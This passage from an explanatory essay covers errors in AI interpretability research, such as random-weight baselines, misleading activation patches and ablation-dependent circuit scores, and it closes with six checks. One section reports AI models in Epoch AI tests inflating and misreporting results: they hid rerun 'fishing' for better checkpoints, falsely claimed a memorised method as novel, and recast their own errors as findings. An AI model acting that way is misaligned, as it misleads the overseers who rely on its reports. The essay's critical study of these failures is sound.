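where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "because" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low, and features mostly responded to one token or a few.

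A label such as "the word 'because'" may be accurate for a feature from a random network. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned the feature or uses it to reach its answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same error with probes, when a researcher can read a concept from an activation and reports that the network computes it. A high average score for labels does not rule out this error, because simple labels are the easiest to get right.

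### Interventions that mislead

Researchers change a model's activations to distinguish information the model uses from information it merely contains. This usually works better than only reading the activations, but it can also create an effect unrelated to how the model normally works.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described one way a false claim can arise when a researcher patches only one direction of an activation. In a simplified example, the activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on a prompt about the Louvre and −1 on a prompt about the Colosseum, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but later layers do read it, and a value of 1 would make them answer "Paris".

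| | First number (ignored by the model) | Second number (normally unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt after the patch | 0 | 1 |

The last row comes from patching along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). If a is the Louvre activation and b the Colosseum activation, the formula is

patched = b + (v·a − v·b) v

The two dot products are 0.71 and −0.71. Their difference is 1.41, and multiplying that by v gives (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The model now answers "Paris" because the patch has set the second number to 1, a value it had in neither prompt. Patching either number alone would not change the answer, because the model ignores the first and the second is the same in both runs. A researcher who sees only the new answer may wrongly conclude that the direction v stores the city.

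Makelov and colleagues argue that a large activation space is likely to contain directions that the model doesn't normally use. A method that searches for the direction with the biggest effect could easily combine one of these with a direction that merely correlates with the answer.

In the reply described earlier, Wu, Geiger and colleagues are right to warn against dismissing a direction just because the model ignores part of it, since a genuine direction found from data may well contain an irrelevant part. But their reply doesn't change the arithmetic above, and researchers can patch the parts separately to see where the effect comes from. They should worry if the whole effect depends on a value that never occurs in an ordinary run.

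Claims about whole circuits have a different weakness, because two different circuits can pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a toy network whose input is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Suppose a researcher proposes that A alone is the circuit and tests this by setting B to zero. The output is still right every time, so the circuit gets a perfect score. B alone would also get a perfect score if A were set to zero instead.

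Asking for the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between A and B, because they are the same size, but a further experiment can rule out both single-component circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both components. In a large network, where one path may matter only in some contexts, it is much harder to know which experiment will separate the candidates.

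The score also depends on how the researcher removes B. Suppose 0 and 1 are equally common inputs, and the researcher replaces B with its value on another randomly chosen input instead of setting it to zero. When X is 1, A keeps the output right. When X is 0, half the time the replacement value is 1, which makes the output wrong. The circuit with A alone now scores 75 per cent instead of 100, although the network and the proposed circuit are unchanged.

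In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found this problem in published methods for scoring circuits in language models, where seemingly minor changes in the ablation greatly affected the scores. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. In the indirect-object example, a researcher might replace the rest of the model's activations with ones from a similar sentence with different names. Those activations still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. If the researcher uses zeros instead, that information is lost and the circuit has to supply it too.

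A faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report which ablation they used. Miller and colleagues released a library with many kinds of ablation, so trying a second one now takes little extra code.

### Professionals, data scientists and amateurs

Professional researchers also make these mistakes, and independent researchers can help find them. University and company researchers developed the saliency methods, SAE scores and circuit tests described above, and they were often the ones who overinterpreted the results. The BERT illusion also affected professional work. Of the three people who showed how unreliable circuit scores can be, two listed themselves as independent.

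Similarly, data scientists tended to over-trust two popular interpretability tools in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study Kaur, Nori and colleagues presented in 2020, according to a summary by Jude (2020). One tool fits a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so the user can look at every curve. The other, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. The researchers interviewed six data scientists to learn which problems with data and models came up in practice, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197.

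These people worked with data for a living, so inexperience alone can't explain the result. The tools explain how inputs affect a prediction but don't show a language model's internal activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about TransformerLens or Neuronpedia. It also doesn't show whether amateurs would have done worse.

AI chatbots have made it easier for amateurs to write something that looks like research. In March 2025, the forum LessWrong published a policy on AI-assisted posts that asked writers to spend at least one minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. That September, the user eggsyntax posted *Your LLM-Assisted Scientific Breakthrough Probably Isn't Real* for people who believed they had made a discovery while talking to a chatbot. People working alone are especially prone to this mistake, because a chatbot may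 encourage an idea that a colleague would have questioned.

The policy and the post are evidence that experienced forum members saw a problem, but they don't show how common it was or how much of it concerned interpretability. None of the studies described above compares amateurs' error rate with professionals'. A forum's list of rejected posts wouldn't provide that comparison either, because moderators reject posts for poor writing as well as for false claims, and many professional errors appear in papers that never pass through a forum. Amateurs may well be wrong more often, since they have less practice and fewer critics, but the size of the difference is unknown.

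### Experiments run by AI models

AI models now make some of the same mistakes on a larger scale. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. It compared their methods with one from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human paper's improvement, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

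Both models reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to look like progress. If results are normally distributed, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. The evaluators found out about the reruns because they had the transcripts, and a reader with only the finished report would probably have missed them.

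Newer models failed much as the newcomers who reinvented probing did. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human paper's method, which it had apparently memorised. Its report didn't mention the paper, so its claim of novelty was false even though the method worked.

Epoch AI also tested models on tasks from its own office, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, but the models still had trouble deciding whether the data meant anything. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

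*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

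That preference is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own experiments. AI checkers can still be very useful. The one described earlier caught problems that human experts had missed, but it could rerun code and compare the results with the written claims, which is easier than deciding whether an experiment was worth doing or whether its main result was an accident.

None of Epoch's tasks was about interpretability, so these results may not carry over exactly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) proposes a method that would suit interpretability well. Evaluators give an AI agent the main question of an unpublished paper and plenty of resources, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent can't have memorised the answer, as it might with the indirect-object circuit, and the reviewers already know the question well. The 2026 paper also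 points out that AI systems can generate papers cheaply, which is a problem for ordinary peer review because someone could produce many papers and submit only the one with the luckiest result.

### Six checks before making a claim

These checks matter once someone wants to tell others that an idea is true. People who are still looking for ideas don't need all of them. The example in the list is a feature that seems to represent medical questions.

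1. Repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, and again with the labels shuffled. If the search finds an equally good "medical" feature there, the original match is not evidence of anything the model learned.
2. Choose the feature and the definition of success, then write new prompts. Vary their length, tone and punctuation, include medical statements and non-medical questions, and report every result, including the failures. Also report how many features, layers and settings the search covered.
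3. Remove the feature and, in a separate run, amplify it. Do the same with random features at the same strength. For a claim about a circuit, try at least two kinds of ablation, and for a claim about a direction, test its parts separately.
4. Look for a simpler explanation. The feature may respond to the word "doctor" or to question marks, and a linear probe or a plain keyword search may do the same job just as well.
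5. Search the earlier literature, including work in natural language processing from before 2021. If an AI model suggested the method, check whether it came from an existing paper.
6. Match the wording to the evidence. "This feature was active on 46 of 50 new medical questions, and amplifying it made GPT-2 small mention doctors more often" is a claim that someone else can check. "GPT-2 understands medicine" is not. The reference list of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives an earlier title for the paper by Heap and colleagues, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The current title makes a narrower claim about automated metrics, which is closer to what their experiments tested, though even that is a little too broad for the smallest models.
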